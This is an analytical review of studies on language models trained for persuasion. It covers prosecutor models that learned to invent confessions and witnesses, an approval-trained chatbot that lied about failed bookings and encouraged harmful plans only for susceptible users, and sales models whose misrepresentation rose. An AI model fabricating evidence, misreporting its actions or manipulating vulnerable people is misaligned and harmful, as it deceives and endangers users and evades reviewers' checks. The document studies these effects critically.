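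The model that played the juror also audited the conversations for each of the 42 tactics. To find fabrications, it compared the prosecutor's messages with the numbered evidence and listed every claim that introduced a specific new fact, such as a named person, an object, a document or a date. Its instructions were to exclude unjustified conclusions, complaints about missing evidence and doubtful cases. If the auditor followed these instructions, its counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

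### How a fabricated confession is reinforced

Suppose the prosecutor tries the same case four times, and the juror's belief rises by 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. To calculate each conversation's *advantage*, GRPO subtracts the group's average, 0.5, from that conversation's score and divides the result by the standard deviation (0.255), which measures how spread out the scores are. The tactics in this example are invented.

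| What the prosecutor did | Rise in belief | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Summarized the evidence vaguely | 0.2 | −1.18 |
| Argued accurately from weak evidence | 0.3 | −0.78 |
| Argued accurately and invented a witness | 0.7 | +0.78 |
| Argued accurately and invented a confession | 0.8 | +1.18 |

Training makes the replies in the last two conversations more probable and those in the first two less probable. In the last two, it reinforces accurate arguments as much as fabrications, because the algorithm applies a single advantage to the whole conversation. But the fabrications appear only in those two conversations, while accurate arguments also appear in the second, which training discourages. Over many such groups, fabrication becomes more common.

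Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the advantages large when the attempts barely differ. Late in training, the four attempts might raise the juror's belief by 0.84, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.88. Their advantages would be −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26, about as large as before, even though the best and worst attempts differ by only 0.04. The prosecutor therefore still gains from adding another piece of invented proof when the juror is almost certain. This may help explain why the trained prosecutors fabricated so much.

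A related method gives credit for each message separately. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards the persuader after every turn for the change in the simulated listener's belief. If μ(t) is the belief after turn t, the rewards over three turns add up to the same total:

(μ(1) − μ(0)) + (μ(2) − μ(1)) + (μ(3) − μ(2)) = μ(3) − μ(0).

If a fabricated confession in the second message produces most of the change, this method assigns most of the credit to that message. The method should help the model learn both effective honest arguments and effective lies faster.

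One of the trained prosecutor's conversations shows how a fabrication can arise. George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the prosecutor's first message, the stubborn juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and explained that the case lacked an eyewitness to the theft or a confession. In its second message, the prosecutor presented a handwritten note in which Gutteridge confessed and "a public-house surveillance video". Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed, because no trial in the collection is later than 1913.

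The prosecutor could tell from the juror's objection what to invent. A fundraising system could learn to use a donor's objections in the same way. When the woman in the school-meals example says she never knows where the money goes, the reply most likely to get her to donate might be "An independent inspector checks every meal," whether or not that is true.

### What changed after 100 steps

With the stubborn juror, both models became much more persuasive and fabricated much more.

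| | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the juror's belief, 4-billion-weight model | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Rise in the juror's belief, 8-billion-weight model | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per conversation | About 1 | More than 6 |

The trained prosecutors raised the juror's confidence in guilt from 10% to an average of about 96%, using more than six invented facts in roughly 1,500 words.

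The number of different misaligned tactics per conversation rose less, by just over 25%. This measure counts each tactic once, however often the prosecutor uses it, so an increase from one fabrication to six hardly affects it. The biggest increases were in false information, misrepresentation and belief coercion, which includes telling the juror what probability to assign. In the theft case, the prosecutor said that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%".

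By the end of training, 73% of conversations with the neutral juror contained at least one fabricated claim, compared with nearly all conversations with the stubborn juror. The stubborn juror's demands for stronger evidence increased fabrication because it had no way to check whether the evidence was real. Such demands would ordinarily give a listener some protection against weak arguments.

The models fabricated about one claim per conversation before training, despite the instruction to be honest, and training made them fabricate more. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a behavior only after the model tries it, so a starting model that rarely fabricated would probably change more slowly. It could still learn to fabricate, because one successful invention in a few hundred attempts can be enough for training to begin reinforcing it.

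The change also carried over to tasks the models had not trained on. Wei and colleagues tested them as a seller persuading someone to view a house, given five facts about it, and as a nutritionist recommending ways to have more energy. In both settings the models fabricated substantially more than before training, and the larger model's fabrications more than doubled. Training a model for one kind of persuasion may therefore make it less honest in another. The nutrition test was narrow, however, because its 28 versions all used combinations of the same five facts.

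Cheng and colleagues had also trained small models as prosecutors in this game, and they describe the results much more favorably. They report that the prosecutors stressed causal links, anticipated counterarguments and handled weak evidence with more care. Both accounts could be accurate, because a message can anticipate an objection skillfully and answer it with an invented document. Someone reading the transcripts for signs of skill could easily miss the invention without the evidence list at hand.

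### Which tactics went with conviction

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reward favored misaligned tactics in general or only some of them. They collected 8,800 conversations between the stubborn juror and prosecutors that had not yet had this training. Some prosecutors had the ordinary prompt, some had a list of permitted and forbidden tactics, and others were told to use only one of the 42 tactics. The auditor recorded which tactics appeared in each conversation.

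A simple comparison of convictions with and without each tactic would be misleading, because some cases have much stronger evidence than others. Suppose prosecutors fabricate mostly when the real evidence is weak. These numbers are invented:

| | Juror's final belief with a fabrication | Juror's final belief without one |
|---|---|---|
| Case with strong evidence | 0.90 (1 conversation) | 0.80 (3 conversations) |
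| Case with weak evidence | 0.50 (3 conversations) | 0.40 (1 conversation) |
| Average over all conversations | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Fabrication raises the juror's belief by 0.10 in both cases, but the overall average makes it seem to lower belief. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues subtracted the average for each case from both the juror's belief and the measure of whether the prosecutor used the tactic. They then did the same for each combination of prompt and model. The *adjusted correlation* is the correlation between the remainders. It measures whether the juror ended up surer than usual for that case when the prosecutor used the tactic more than usual.

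Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information, the tactics that training increased most, had some of the highest adjusted correlations. But several acceptable tactics also had high correlations, including logical appeal and anchoring, in which the persuader uses an early piece of information as a reference point for what follows. The result for logical appeal makes sense because the juror was instructed to weigh evidence rationally.

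Training increased fabrication a lot, even though honest argument also worked. Wei and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't distinguish between the two, so training can reinforce whichever effective behavior is easiest to find. Fabrication probably also had more room to increase. GRPO can reinforce only differences between attempts at the same case, and a prosecutor arguing from a list of evidence already uses logical appeals almost all the time. The prosecutor also has a fixed supply of real evidence but can always invent more witnesses.

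The adjusted correlations still don't prove that the tactics caused the convictions. The prosecutor, like the human persuaders in PersuasionForGood, can change tactics in response to the listener. In a forgery case, the juror already put the probability of guilt at 0.92 when the trained prosecutor declared that it was "98% or higher". If prosecutors tend to make such declarations when they are already winning, belief coercion will look more effective than it is. The correlations may understate the effect of fabrication, since prosecutors have more reason to invent evidence when the juror resists.

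The tactics that correlated highly with success also became more common with training, but this doesn't show that they caused the success. GRPO reinforces everything in a successful conversation, so a tactic that merely accompanies success would show the same pattern. A better test would compare the juror's average belief under each of the 42 single-tactic instructions, because the researchers chose those instructions before the conversation began. If the adjustment treats each instruction as a separate prompt, it removes that comparison.

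### Deception or error

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a prosecutor invents a confession knowing that the list of evidence contains none. If the prosecutor cites a confession without noticing that it isn't on the list, they call it *hallucination*, the usual term for false statements that a language model presents as fact.

To tell them apart, they collected fabricated claims that each model had written at steps 0, 50 and 100 of training. They then asked the model, as it was at each of those steps, whether the claims were true. They asked in two ways:

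- *Direct question:* the model received the case and the evidence and judged the claim, without any role to play.
- *Question in role:* the model received the conversation up to the point just before the fabrication. The judge then interrupted and required the prosecutor to answer truthfully.

For example, one case concerned Francis Smith, whom prosecutors accused of murdering Thomas Millwood in 1804 during a scare about a ghost in Hammersmith. The claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. (This is an odd choice, because the auditor's instructions said not to count statements that something was absent. It suggests that some of the supposed fabrications were milder than the definition implies.)

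The fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize as false, so they seem to have become cruder. But the models themselves became worse at recognizing fabrications as training went on, and they made more mistakes while playing their role than when asked directly.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications came from both deception and hallucination. The direct question gives the best evidence for hallucination. If a model has the evidence in front of it and no case to argue, but still accepts an invented claim as true, the original claim is hard to call a deliberate lie.

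The rest of the test is harder to interpret because all the claims were supposed to be false. A model that had become more inclined to answer "true" to any claim would seem to have lost its ability to detect fabrications. Thousands of words asserting that the evidence proves guilt might well make a model more likely to answer "true". Adding true claims to the same test would show whether this happened.

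The extra mistakes made in role are also ambiguous. Wei and colleagues attribute them to increased hallucination under pressure. But a prosecutor trained to secure convictions might also call a helpful falsehood true because admitting it was false would weaken its case, and the question asked in role would then be measuring deception.

A correct answer doesn't prove deception either. A model can recognize an error when asked about the sentence, even if it didn't check for one while writing. People often find errors when proofreading that they didn't notice as they wrote.

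The distinction makes little difference to the listener, who receives the same false claim either way. It matters more to a developer, because better knowledge of the evidence could reduce a model's accidental errors but would not stop training from reinforcing falsehoods that earn a reward.

### How far to trust the juror and the auditor

The evidence that outcome-only training increases fabrication is strong within this game. The effect was large, appeared in both main models, and recurred when Wei and colleagues tried a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. How often a much larger model would fabricate after the same training is unknown. It might make fewer mistakes at the start, which would give training less to reinforce, but it could also invent evidence that is much harder to spot.

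Human reviewers only partly validated the audit. They agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on the 11 misaligned tactics, but they checked only 30 conversations, all from untrained models or models trained with a penalty for misaligned tactics. They checked none from models after outcome-only training, which produced the most fabrications. Because they judged whether each tactic was present, their agreement also doesn't directly confirm the rise from one fabricated claim to six.

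Using one model as both juror and auditor creates another weakness. If the model doesn't recognize a phrase as pressure, the phrase may sway the juror and also escape the audit. This is less of a problem for fabrication, because the auditor has the evidence list and the juror doesn't. Wei and colleagues also ran a check with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from a different company, as the juror. The relationship between persuasion and misaligned tactics looked much the same, so the results don't depend entirely on which model is the juror.

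A second model may be a poor substitute for a human listener, because models can be strangely easy to persuade. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models under sustained pressure came to assert that the Earth is flat. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes research finding that larger models and those that reason before answering are harder to persuade. Using these models as listeners would help only if they resisted unsupported claims in particular, since the stubborn juror was also harder to persuade and drew more fabrication.

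*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's arguments with a program that repeated the same sentence every turn, "This proposition is true," followed by the proposition. The repeated sentence moved an ordinary simulated listener about 8 percentage points more than GPT-5 did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the listener by less than a point, while the repeated sentence moved it by 89.

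This casts doubt on the apparent power of belief coercion. The Old Bailey juror has to output a probability, and the prosecutor's messages state what that probability is. The juror is a language model and may simply be influenced by the stated number. Moore and colleagues didn't test the model used as the juror, so the size of any such effect in this game is unknown, but training would reinforce exploiting it just as readily as making a good argument.

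Moore and colleagues also built a listener that keeps a small network of related beliefs, breaks each message into claims, and updates the relevant beliefs. The repeated sentence persuaded this listener less than GPT-5 did. It ranked last among six persuaders with this listener, but second with the ordinary one. Training against the two listeners would therefore probably produce different tactics, although nobody has yet trained a persuader on each and compared the results.

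Real people also varied more than either juror. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, people who talked with GPT-5 fell into two groups of similar size, one that moved by about 4 points on average and another that moved by about 44. The stubborn juror ended up almost certain on average, despite its instructions. The people were discussing opinions, not the facts of a trial, but the contrast suggests that telling a model to be stubborn doesn't make it stubborn in the way a person is.

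### Which amplified tactics would work on people

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared people and models on the same arguments. The researchers used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that changed their mind. They assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply.

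The best model matched the real poster's reaction for only about 59% of the replies and the worst for about 54%, when guessing would have matched 50%. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the posters scored between 0.079 and 0.178. The models agreed with one another considerably more, with scores from 0.19 to 0.55. This makes it less reassuring that a persuader's success carries over to another model, as it did with DeepSeek and in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, because the second model may share the first one's peculiarities.

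All eight models also became harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as outside observers. One version of Gemini wrongly accepted a reply in 8.6% of its judgments as an observer, down from 37.6%. The Old Bailey juror has to decide the case itself, so it is closer to the role in which models are easier to persuade.

*Fabrication* would probably work on people, provided the claims were plausible. On ChangeMyView, replies with new content were more likely to change a person's mind, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Links to sources helped persuade both people and models. An invented document provides new content and apparent evidence, and in the experiments on policy opinions, listeners hardly noticed inaccurate claims.

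In the 2025 political experiments, instructing a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive, but a model arguing about national policy has many true facts to choose from. A prosecutor with seven items of evidence or a fundraiser with a two-line fact sheet has few. When those run out, the alternative to lying may be a much weaker argument, so fabrication is likely to help more in such settings.

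Most people would also catch the crudest inventions, such as surveillance video in a Victorian courtroom. Training on real listeners might therefore produce fewer fabrications than training on a juror that accepts every claim, but the remaining fabrications would be the ones that people failed to notice.

*False authority* seems less likely to work on people. Chen and colleagues found that replies combining logic, emotion and credibility persuaded models 66% of the time on average and people 57%. Half the replies in the sample had succeeded by design, so these rates are useful only for comparison. The other combinations that included an appeal to credibility showed the same pattern. Moore and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs less when the persuader relied more on authority, both in 32 of their own conversations and in 750 earlier debates. They call this analysis exploratory,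 and it covers honest references to experts as well as false ones. Still, the findings suggest that a simulated listener could reward impersonating an official more than people would.

The evidence on *belief coercion* is mixed. Replies with definitive words such as "certainly" were slightly more likely to persuade people on ChangeMyView, but such words made no detectable difference to the models. The models did respond to a bare assertion in the other study, but a message containing only an assertion is a different test from a few confident words in a long argument. Neither study tested a demand that the listener update her belief to 90%. Of the three tactics that training increased most, belief coercion seems most likely to depend on the listener being a model.

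*Emotional pressure*, by contrast, may work better on people than on models. Replies that relied on emotion alone changed people's minds 42% of the time and models' minds 24% of the time. There were only about 60 such replies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But if emotion does work better on people, training against models will reward guilt and fear too little. Wei and colleagues did not include guilt in their count of misaligned tactics, so the count would not have shown an increase in it. A fundraising system that learned from real donors might therefore fabricate less than these prosecutors and use considerably more emotional pressure.

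## Tactics aimed at susceptible people

A guilt trip that annoys most real donors may work very well on a few, and a policy that bases each reply on the conversation so far can learn to use guilt only on those few.

### The gain from manipulating a minority

Suppose 10,000 people talk to the school-meals system, and 200 of them (2%) are unusually susceptible to guilt. The system can give the honest reply or say, "A child will go hungry tonight because of you." The table gives invented probabilities that a person donates a dollar.

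| | Honest reply | Guilt trip |
|---|---|---|
| Most people (9,800) | 50% | 40% |
| Susceptible people (200) | 50% | 90% |

If everyone gets the honest reply, the system raises $5,000. If everyone gets the guilt trip, it raises $4,100. A system that had to treat everyone alike would therefore learn to be honest. But a system that can tell who is susceptible can use both replies and raise

9,800 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.9 = $5,080.

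The extra $80 is less than a cent per conversation, but training can still reinforce the guilt trip. If GRPO compares several attempts with the same susceptible simulated listener, the guilt trip raises 40 cents more on average than the honest reply, and results from the other 9,800 people don't affect the comparison.

If a system guilt-trips users in 2% of conversations, and a reviewer scores each honest conversation 1 and each manipulative one 0, the average score falls only from 1 to 0.98. Someone who reads 50 random transcripts has a 36% chance of finding no guilt trip (0.98⁵⁰). If the developer tests the system only on made-up users who show no sign of being susceptible, the tests won't reveal the problem, however many conversations they include.

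In practice the system can only guess who is susceptible. If the probability is p, the guilt trip raises the expected donation when

0.4p > 0.1(1 − p),

which means when p is above 20%. A system following this rule would use guilt on someone who is probably not susceptible, so its mistakes would affect ordinary listeners too.

### Training a chatbot for approval

Williams and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence that training can produce this kind of targeting. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already received safety training, separately in four settings. The reward was the user's approval rather than a donation or a change of opinion.

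| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as steal or return to drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice | The user is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | Leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
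| Politics | The user's question reveals a political position | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Another language model then played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by how likely the model was to give it, so an even chance of a 6 or an 8 counted as a 7.

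In each round of training, the researchers labeled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of replies to the same message. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though the original chatbot had rarely misbehaved outside some advice conversations. In one booking conversation, the error message included an instruction not to give false information, but the trained chatbot said it had reserved the table. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights.

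The advice setting is the least realistic of the four. Simulated users who took the risky step, such as skipping transplant medication, had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly, whereas in reality skipping that medication usually has bad results.

### Finding two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behavior. This is plausible for booking, since the error is hidden, but many people who confide in a therapy chatbot would prefer good advice to encouragement. The researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot endorsed their harmful plans, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot also saw notes describing gameable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent.

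The chatbot learned to encourage gameable users' harmful plans even when only 2% of users were gameable, while treating the other 98% appropriately. The researchers showed it the same message from two versions of a chef called Mateo, one independent and one gullible, about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered the independent Mateo help in understanding his anger. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

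The selection step may explain how so few users could have this effect. In a batch of 160 conversations, about three would be with gameable users, and the top sixteenth is ten conversations. If all three were rated highly enough to be among those ten, 2% of the users would supply 30% of the positive examples.

Removing words like "gullible" from the notes would not solve the problem. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues changed what the chatbot could learn about them:

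- *Favorite color.* The notes suggested only that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when the notes called users gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
- *Subtle differences in the first message.* There were no notes. The chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but had no trouble after a second exchange.
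- *Identical openings.* The chatbot could learn about the user only from how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

In the last experiment, roughly a fifth of the harmful conversations were with users who would have preferred good advice. Williams and colleagues expect the two rates to depend on how common gameable users are, for the same reason that the guilt trip is worth using only above a certain probability. In the published version of the paper, they add that the incentive to target gameable users depends partly on how easy those users are to identify.

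### How the safeguards fared

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could make a developer think the problem was solved. The table shows scores for chatbots trained in the therapy setting, and lower scores look safer.

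| Test | Before training | All users gameable | 2% gameable | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing answers to match the user's opinion | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Biased feedback on the user's work | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Toxic language | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on these tests. The tests don't include the notes that set off the harmful behavior, so they measure how the chatbot treats everyone else.

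The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, and the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. It told someone interested in a film festival that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter's input included the failed booking, and the researchers' instructions classed hiding an error as deception, but many such conversations still got through. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful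 conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) says this is like whack-a-mole, in that blocking one form of manipulation leads to a subtler one because the incentive remains. That seems right for the booking setting, but filters did reduce harm in other settings. The experiments also tested only one rather weak judge, so a better filter might work considerably better.

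A more direct test, modeled on the two Mateos, is to keep the message the same, change what the system knows about the person, and compare the replies. This can reveal targeting that doesn't show up in an average, but only if the developer varies the right trait, and few developers would think to test one like favorite color.

### From approval to donations

The experiments rewarded user approval, so they are limited evidence of which tactics a donation reward would favor. The gameable therapy users already wanted to do something harmful, and the chatbot earned high ratings by agreeing with them. A fundraising system that agreed with a woman who wanted to keep her two dollars would get no reward. The lies about bookings are more relevant, since a false claim about a charity could also go unnoticed until after the conversation.

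Persuasive dialogue systems could probably learn to target people the way the chatbot did. This requires listeners who respond differently to manipulation, clues that distinguish them, and a model that sometimes produces manipulative replies. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about them. A persuasive system, however, always talks to the person whose response determines its reward, and Zeng and colleagues' fundraising policy even receives a running estimate of that person's personality.

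The small average gain from personalization in the political experiments, 0.43 points, is only partly reassuring. The average would be about the same if personalization moved 2% of listeners by about 21 points and had no effect on the rest. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average can't rule it out.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they involved no real users. The researchers told the simulated gameable users what to reward, so the results show that training can find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues found similar effects with human raters in lower-stakes tasks. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something dangerous occurred on platforms known to optimize user feedback. This is weak evidence because those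 platforms may also attract more vulnerable people.

### Manipulative advice in a trial with 233 people

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested manipulation on people, using systems prompted rather than trained to manipulate. They randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. The manipulative version had a hidden aim, which was to steer the user toward a particular harmful option. The third version had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt, urgency and invented evidence.

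Each person considered three hypothetical situations, either purchases such as a fitness tracker or emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. They rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked with the system for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

| Change in preferred option | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
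| Purchases: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, but these are the ones in its results and detailed tables.)

The effect sizes (Cohen's h) for switching to a harmful option, relative to the neutral version, were 0.68 and 0.64 for purchases, and 0.68 and 0.67 for emotional problems. Cohen's h measures the difference between two percentages, and 0.5 is conventionally considered medium and 0.8 large. The rates include people who switched from one harmful option to another, as well as those who started with the good one.

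Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm, because adding the list of tactics made no detectable difference. But the version without the list was also instructed to consider the weaknesses associated with the person's personality before choosing a strategy, so it had more than a hidden aim. The comparison is also imprecise, because 114 purchase decisions in each manipulative group give a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points.

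All three versions received the person's personality scores, so the trial can't show whether knowing them made manipulation more effective. The model did adapt its tactics to the topic. The version with the list used urgency in 3.0% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional problems. It used guilt more often in replies about emotional problems (5.1%) than in those about purchases (2.4%).

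Most people found the manipulative systems helpful. In the purchase conversations, 87% found the version without the list helpful and 79% the version with it, compared with 97.5% for the neutral system. Only 13% and 29%, respectively, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the manipulative versions, although the researchers hadn't asked about this directly. User ratings would therefore be a poor way to detect manipulation.

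The large effects may not carry over to real decisions. Nobody bought anything, and participants chose on behalf of an imaginary user, which may have made them more willing to follow the system's advice.

### Who is most susceptible

Sabour and colleagues also found that people with lower self-esteem made worse decisions about purchases, while people who felt more bound by social obligations made better decisions about emotional problems. The paper discusses unemployment and trust in AI as well, but neither was associated with decisions at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

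Even the two significant results are doubtful. The researchers tested 27 personal and background factors in each of the two domains, and about three of those 54 tests would be expected to look significant by chance if no factor had any effect. They also combined all three versions of the system without testing whether a trait mattered more when the system was manipulative, so lower self-esteem may go with worse choices in general rather than with being easier to manipulate. The trial excluded people who reported a physical or mental illness, some of whom may be among the most susceptible.

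*When AI Persuades* (2026), a study of misleading explanations from AI systems, found that people aged 18 to 24 trusted misleading explanations about as much as sound ones, while every older group trusted the misleading ones significantly less. The youngest relied most on the explanation, and older people drew more on what they already knew. This suggests that young adults may be easier to mislead with a fluent argument, though trusting an explanation does not mean that someone will donate or change their mind.

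Researchers need to vary personalization at random to find out whether it makes some people easier to manipulate. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) randomly varied both personalization and whether the assistant's hidden aim was harmful or beneficial to the user, among 1,035 people in the United States and Britain.

A trained system may identify susceptible people before researchers can describe them. It can learn from many more than 233 people, and it can use any clue that predicts its reward, even one that has nothing to do with why the person is susceptible.

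## Sales agents trained on purchases and profit

A shop already records every purchase and its profit, so it could use either as an outcome reward. Researchers have tried both with simulated customers. Rewarding purchases favors whichever pitch gets the customer to buy, but profit also depends on the price, so a system trained on profit may learn to turn down an unprofitable sale.

### Learning from the winning pitch

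El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics. The title is their name for competitive success that makes a model less honest or less safe. The training had four steps:

1. The model received a product description from Amazon and wrote two one-paragraph pitches for the product. Its instructions were to encourage customers to buy while "staying true to the provided description".
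2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both pitches, commented on them and chose which product to buy.
3. The researchers kept the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other.
4. They trained the model to reproduce the winners from 1,024 products.

In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Unlike a vote on the whole pitch, a comment can show which sentence worked.

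Each customer had a short character sketch. The paper's examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou later repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

Customers had to buy one of the two products, so "sales" means the share of choices the trained model won against the untrained one, minus the 50% expected if they were equally persuasive. A gain of 6 points means the trained model's pitch won 56% of the time. It doesn't mean a shop would sell 6% more, because these customers couldn't decline to buy.

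GPT-4o then looked for misrepresentation in pitches for another 1,024 products. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone.

| Customers | Model and training | Sales gain (pp) | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character sketches | Qwen, winning pitches only | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% |
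| Character sketches | Qwen, with comments | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Character sketches | Llama, winning pitches only | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Character sketches | Llama, with comments | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen, winning pitches only | +3.99 | 1.17% → 1.27% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen, with comments | +7.75 | 1.17% → 1.24% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama, winning pitches only | +8.82 | 2.44% → 2.70% |
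| Demographic profiles | Llama, with comments | +7.09 | 2.44% → 3.58% |

### A 6.3% gain and a 14.0% rise

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama. The version trained only on winning pitches gained 6.3 points in sales, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The version trained with comments gained 5.9 points, and its misrepresentation rose by 14.0%. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric.

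The 14.0% is also a relative increase on a very low rate, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked each set three times. In two of the checks it flagged 26 pitches from each model, so the whole rise comes from the other check, in which it flagged 18 of the untrained model's pitches and 28 of the trained model's.

The untrained models also indicate how noisy these rates are. Qwen's rate before training was 0.91% in one experiment and 1.17% in the other, although the choice of customers can't affect a model that hasn't been trained on them yet. That gap is half the rise from 0.91% to 1.43% that El and Zou attribute to training.

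Still, all eight rates in the table went up, and their average rose from 1.70% to 2.06%. Training probably made misrepresentation slightly more common, by about one more pitch in every 280.

The evidence that sales and misrepresentation rise together is weaker. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most when its sales hardly changed, and its biggest sales gain, 7.75 points, came with almost no extra misrepresentation. El and Zou report strong positive correlations between performance and harmful behavior in eight of ten cases across sales, elections and social media. But each correlation uses at most three data points, one for the untrained model and one for each trained version.

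The additional misrepresentation also can't explain much of the gain in sales. The version of Llama trained with comments produced about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. Even if each of those pitches had gone from winning half its comparisons to winning all of them, they would account for only about 0.16 points of the 5.93-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as a livelier style or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. For example, one trained model's pitch for the watch case praised its "high-quality materials".

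The true rates could be considerably higher than reported. GPT-4o was instructed to check whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimizes unfair or deceptive conduct, which does not directly test whether the pitch itself is false. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on eight of ten flagged pitches and all ten unflagged ones. But if 5% of the unflagged pitches were misleading, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 60% of the time.

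After training, these models misled far less than the Old Bailey prosecutors did. They started from a much lower rate, so training had few false claims to reinforce. They also wrote only one message, before any customer had objected, and a product description usually contains enough true material for one paragraph. These advantages might not last in a longer sales conversation. A model that learned to lie in another task could also lie when selling, as the prosecutors did when they had to sell a house.

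### What people chose

El and Zou also tested the pitches on people. For 49 products, they asked participants whether a description by the untrained Llama or one by the version trained with comments would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the same share as with simulated customers.

The result is good evidence that the pitches also appeal to people, although it is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests. That calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, but they came from 38 people and 49 products, and one good pitch could win many choices. Nobody bought anything, and participants could only say which description they preferred, not that they wanted neither product.

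At a rate of 2.6%, GPT-4o would have flagged a misrepresentation in only about one of the trained model's 49 pitches, so the result is not evidence that deception increases sales.

El and Zou suggest that training on real people might reduce misrepresentation, because they can check claims against what they know. Real purchases offer a further safeguard that donations usually lack, because customers can return goods. Suppose an honest pitch sells 50 watch cases at a profit of $5 each, and the silicone claim sells 56. If the shop's reward is profit on the day of sale, the false claim wins by $280 to $250. But if a quarter of the misled customers return the case, and each return costs the shop $3 on top of the lost profit, the false claim earns

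42 × $5 − 14 × $3 = $168.

The developer would have to wait several weeks for this reward, and it would catch only lies that annoy customers enough to make them return the product.

### Profit from several buyers

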